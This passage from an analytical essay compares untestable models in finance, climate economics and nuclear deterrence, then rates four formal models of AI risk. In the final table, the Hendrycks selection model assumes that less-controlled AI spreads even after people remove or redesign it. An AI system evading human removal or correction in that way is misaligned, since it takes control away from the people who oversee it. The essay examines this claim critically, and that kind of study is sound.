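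Many financial models relied on the same experience. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a model at the rating agency Moody's gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. Regional falls had happened before, so investors tried to protect themselves by combining mortgages from many places.

A hypothetical security pools mortgages from ten regions. Each region has a 10% chance of a fall in house prices, and investors lose money only if prices fall in at least five regions. If the regions are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.16%. If prices always fall in all ten regions together, the chance is 10%, about 60 times as high. An analyst could try many assumptions about interest rates and borrowers' incomes and find the low figure robust, as long as every version of the model treated the regions as independent.

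Analysts at the bank Lehman Brothers were about right on what a housing crash would do, but this did not protect the bank from their bad estimate of how likely a crash was. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, reports that in 2005 the analysts calculated that a pool of risky mortgages would lose about 17% of its value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They gave this scenario a 5% chance. Prices then fell by more than a quarter nationwide, and Lehman went bankrupt in 2008.

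### Climate damage that nobody had measured

Climate economists faced an untestable conclusion earlier than AI researchers did. They use integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with a model of economic growth, to estimate how much harm another ton of carbon dioxide will do. A damage function in each model turns warming into lost output. In William Nordhaus's DICE, the best-known of these models, one version of the function is roughly

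share of output lost = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius. Martin Weitzman proposed an alternative in 2012. He added (T/6.081)^6.754 inside the outer brackets, which makes 6 degrees of warming halve the world's output.

| Warming | Loss with the first formula | Loss with Weitzman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
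| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

Researchers cannot distinguish between these formulas using data from a world that has warmed by one or two degrees. Economists have the same trouble with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck called economic models of climate change "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objected that their damage functions had no basis in theory or data, and that the models could not be used to assess a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important reason to act. He also thought their apparent precision misled people. He still supported government action, and later surveyed experts about the chance of very large losses and used their answers to argue for a higher carbon price than the models had suggested.

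Defenders of the models, including Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock in a 2017 review, replied that governments need an estimate because they have to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. Leaving climate damage out of the calculation treats it as zero, and a US appeals court had already objected when a regulator set fuel standards that way. A model's assumptions are at least explicit, so others can find and correct them. An expert's survey estimate also rests on assumptions, but they are harder to see.

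Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel then used data from 166 countries to compare output in warmer and cooler years. In *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (2015), they estimated that continued high emissions would make the world about 23% poorer by 2100 than it would be without further warming, a far greater loss than the older damage functions implied.

Much of the gap depends on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth. If a warmer climate lowers a country's output by 1% once, the country is 1% poorer after 50 years, but if slower growth takes off a further 1% every year, it is 39% poorer. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tried 800 versions of the statistical model in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (2021), and many predicted past data about equally well. Among the best versions in which heat affects growth, the estimated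 effect on GDP in 2100 ranged from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. The best versions in which heat affects only the level of output gave losses of around 1% to 3%, close to the older models.

New data can also mislead. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues estimated that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income to climate change by mid-century. Critics found that faulty figures from one country, Uzbekistan, had a large effect on the results, and the journal retracted the paper in December 2025.

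Pindyck's complaint that damage functions have no basis in data is much weaker today than in 2013. Researchers have measured how heat affects deaths, harvests and work, and the US Environmental Protection Agency used such studies in 2023 when it put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $190, up from the government's earlier figure of $51. His other complaints have held up better. The agency's estimate ranges from $120 to $340 depending on how much weight it gives to the future, a choice that researchers can't settle with temperature data, and no modern economy has gone through 6 degrees of warming.

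### Deterrence theory without a nuclear war

Nuclear strategists have even less evidence, because the event their theories are about has never happened. Stephen Walt's *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) criticized the growing use of mathematics in their field. Walt judged theories by whether they were logically consistent, original and empirically valid. He argued that formal theorists did well on consistency, but that many restated familiar ideas in equations and did little to test them.

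Several formal theorists answered Walt in the same journal. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that consistency has to come first, because anyone can derive both a prediction and its opposite from a contradictory theory, so no evidence could count against it. Frank Zagare made a similar case in a reply titled *All Mortis, No Rigor*. Walt agreed that consistency matters but still denied that it makes a theory important or true.

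Formal analysis can expose contradictions, such as one in deterrence theory. Suppose a country could gain 10 by seizing territory from a rival, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The rival threatens nuclear retaliation. But once it has lost the territory, retaliating would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 1,000, so a rational government would not do it. The attacker knows this and should ignore the threat. Strategists who said that the threat of certain destruction kept the peace between two rational sides had not explained why anyone would believe the threat.

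Schelling's answer was that a crisis can get out of hand even if nobody chooses war. If the chance of this is *p*, attacking is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

which is negative when *p* is above about 1%. Robert Powell developed models of this kind in detail in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). They make deterrence consistent, but whether it works now depends on *p*, and the mathematics can't supply that number.

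The historical record can't provide a direct test either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. If the yearly risk of one had been 5%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only 2%. At a yearly risk of 1% the chance would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, even though 1% would mean about one nuclear war per century. A few decades without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence about a small yearly risk, and weaker still if AI kept becoming more capable.

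Formal theory has done better with crises that did happen. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one country threatened another and a stronger country tried to protect the target. They found that protection failed more often when the protector and the target had a formal alliance, which is puzzling if alliances deter attacks. In 1994, James Fearon explained this result with a game-theoretic model. Attackers usually know about an alliance before they make a threat, so the less determined ones don't threaten allied countries, and those that still do are harder to deter.

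Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 countries want to attack a neighbor and 20 of them are very determined. If the neighbors have no allies, all 100 countries make threats, and 23 attack after another country steps in. If the neighbors have allies, only the 20 determined countries make threats, and 15 attack. The alliances prevent eight attacks, yet the share of threats that end in an attack rises from 23% to 75%.

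Anyone who studies AI agreements will have to watch for the same effect. Governments may insist on strict inspection only with the rivals they trust least, so agreements with inspections could break down more often than others even if inspections help.

### Four models of AI risk by these standards

One model from each family shows how these standards apply. In Fershtman and Judd's delegation model, owners hire aggressive managers to intimidate a rival.

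| | Growth (Restrepo) | Selection (Hendrycks) | Race (Armstrong and colleagues) | Delegation (Fershtman and Judd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Conditional | Possible | Conditional | Conditional |
| Deciding assumption | Machines can do all essential work, and compute grows without limit | Less-controlled AI spreads faster even after people remove or redesign it | Precautions slow a developer down, and only the winner's precautions matter | Rivals know the agent's instructions and back down |
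| Robustness | Holds for many ways of combining tasks, but not if people insist on human work | Reverses if removal or redesign outweighs the advantage | Other models agree on the danger of a large gap between winning and losing, but not on the effect of a worse disaster | Reverses when firms compete on price |
| Checkable part | Compute that machines need for particular jobs | Sales of systems that differ only in how much people control them | Time that developers lose to safety work | Whether rivals can verify an agent's instructions |

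None of the four supports a claim about likelihood without further evidence. Hendrycks presents his conclusion as a prediction, but his argument shows only that it could come true. The kind of model Cowen asked for could support the conditional claim by specifying how strong competition must be to produce the outcome and what people would have to do to prevent it.

Checking an assumption can sometimes rule out an explanation without new mathematics. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles after an enemy had destroyed the leadership, looks like an extreme case of strategic delegation, but the model by Fershtman and Judd cannot explain why the Soviet Union built it. A commitment can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government kept the system secret. The public learned of it only after the Cold War. A better explanation is that leaders who could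 count on retaliation after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch at the first, possibly false, warning.
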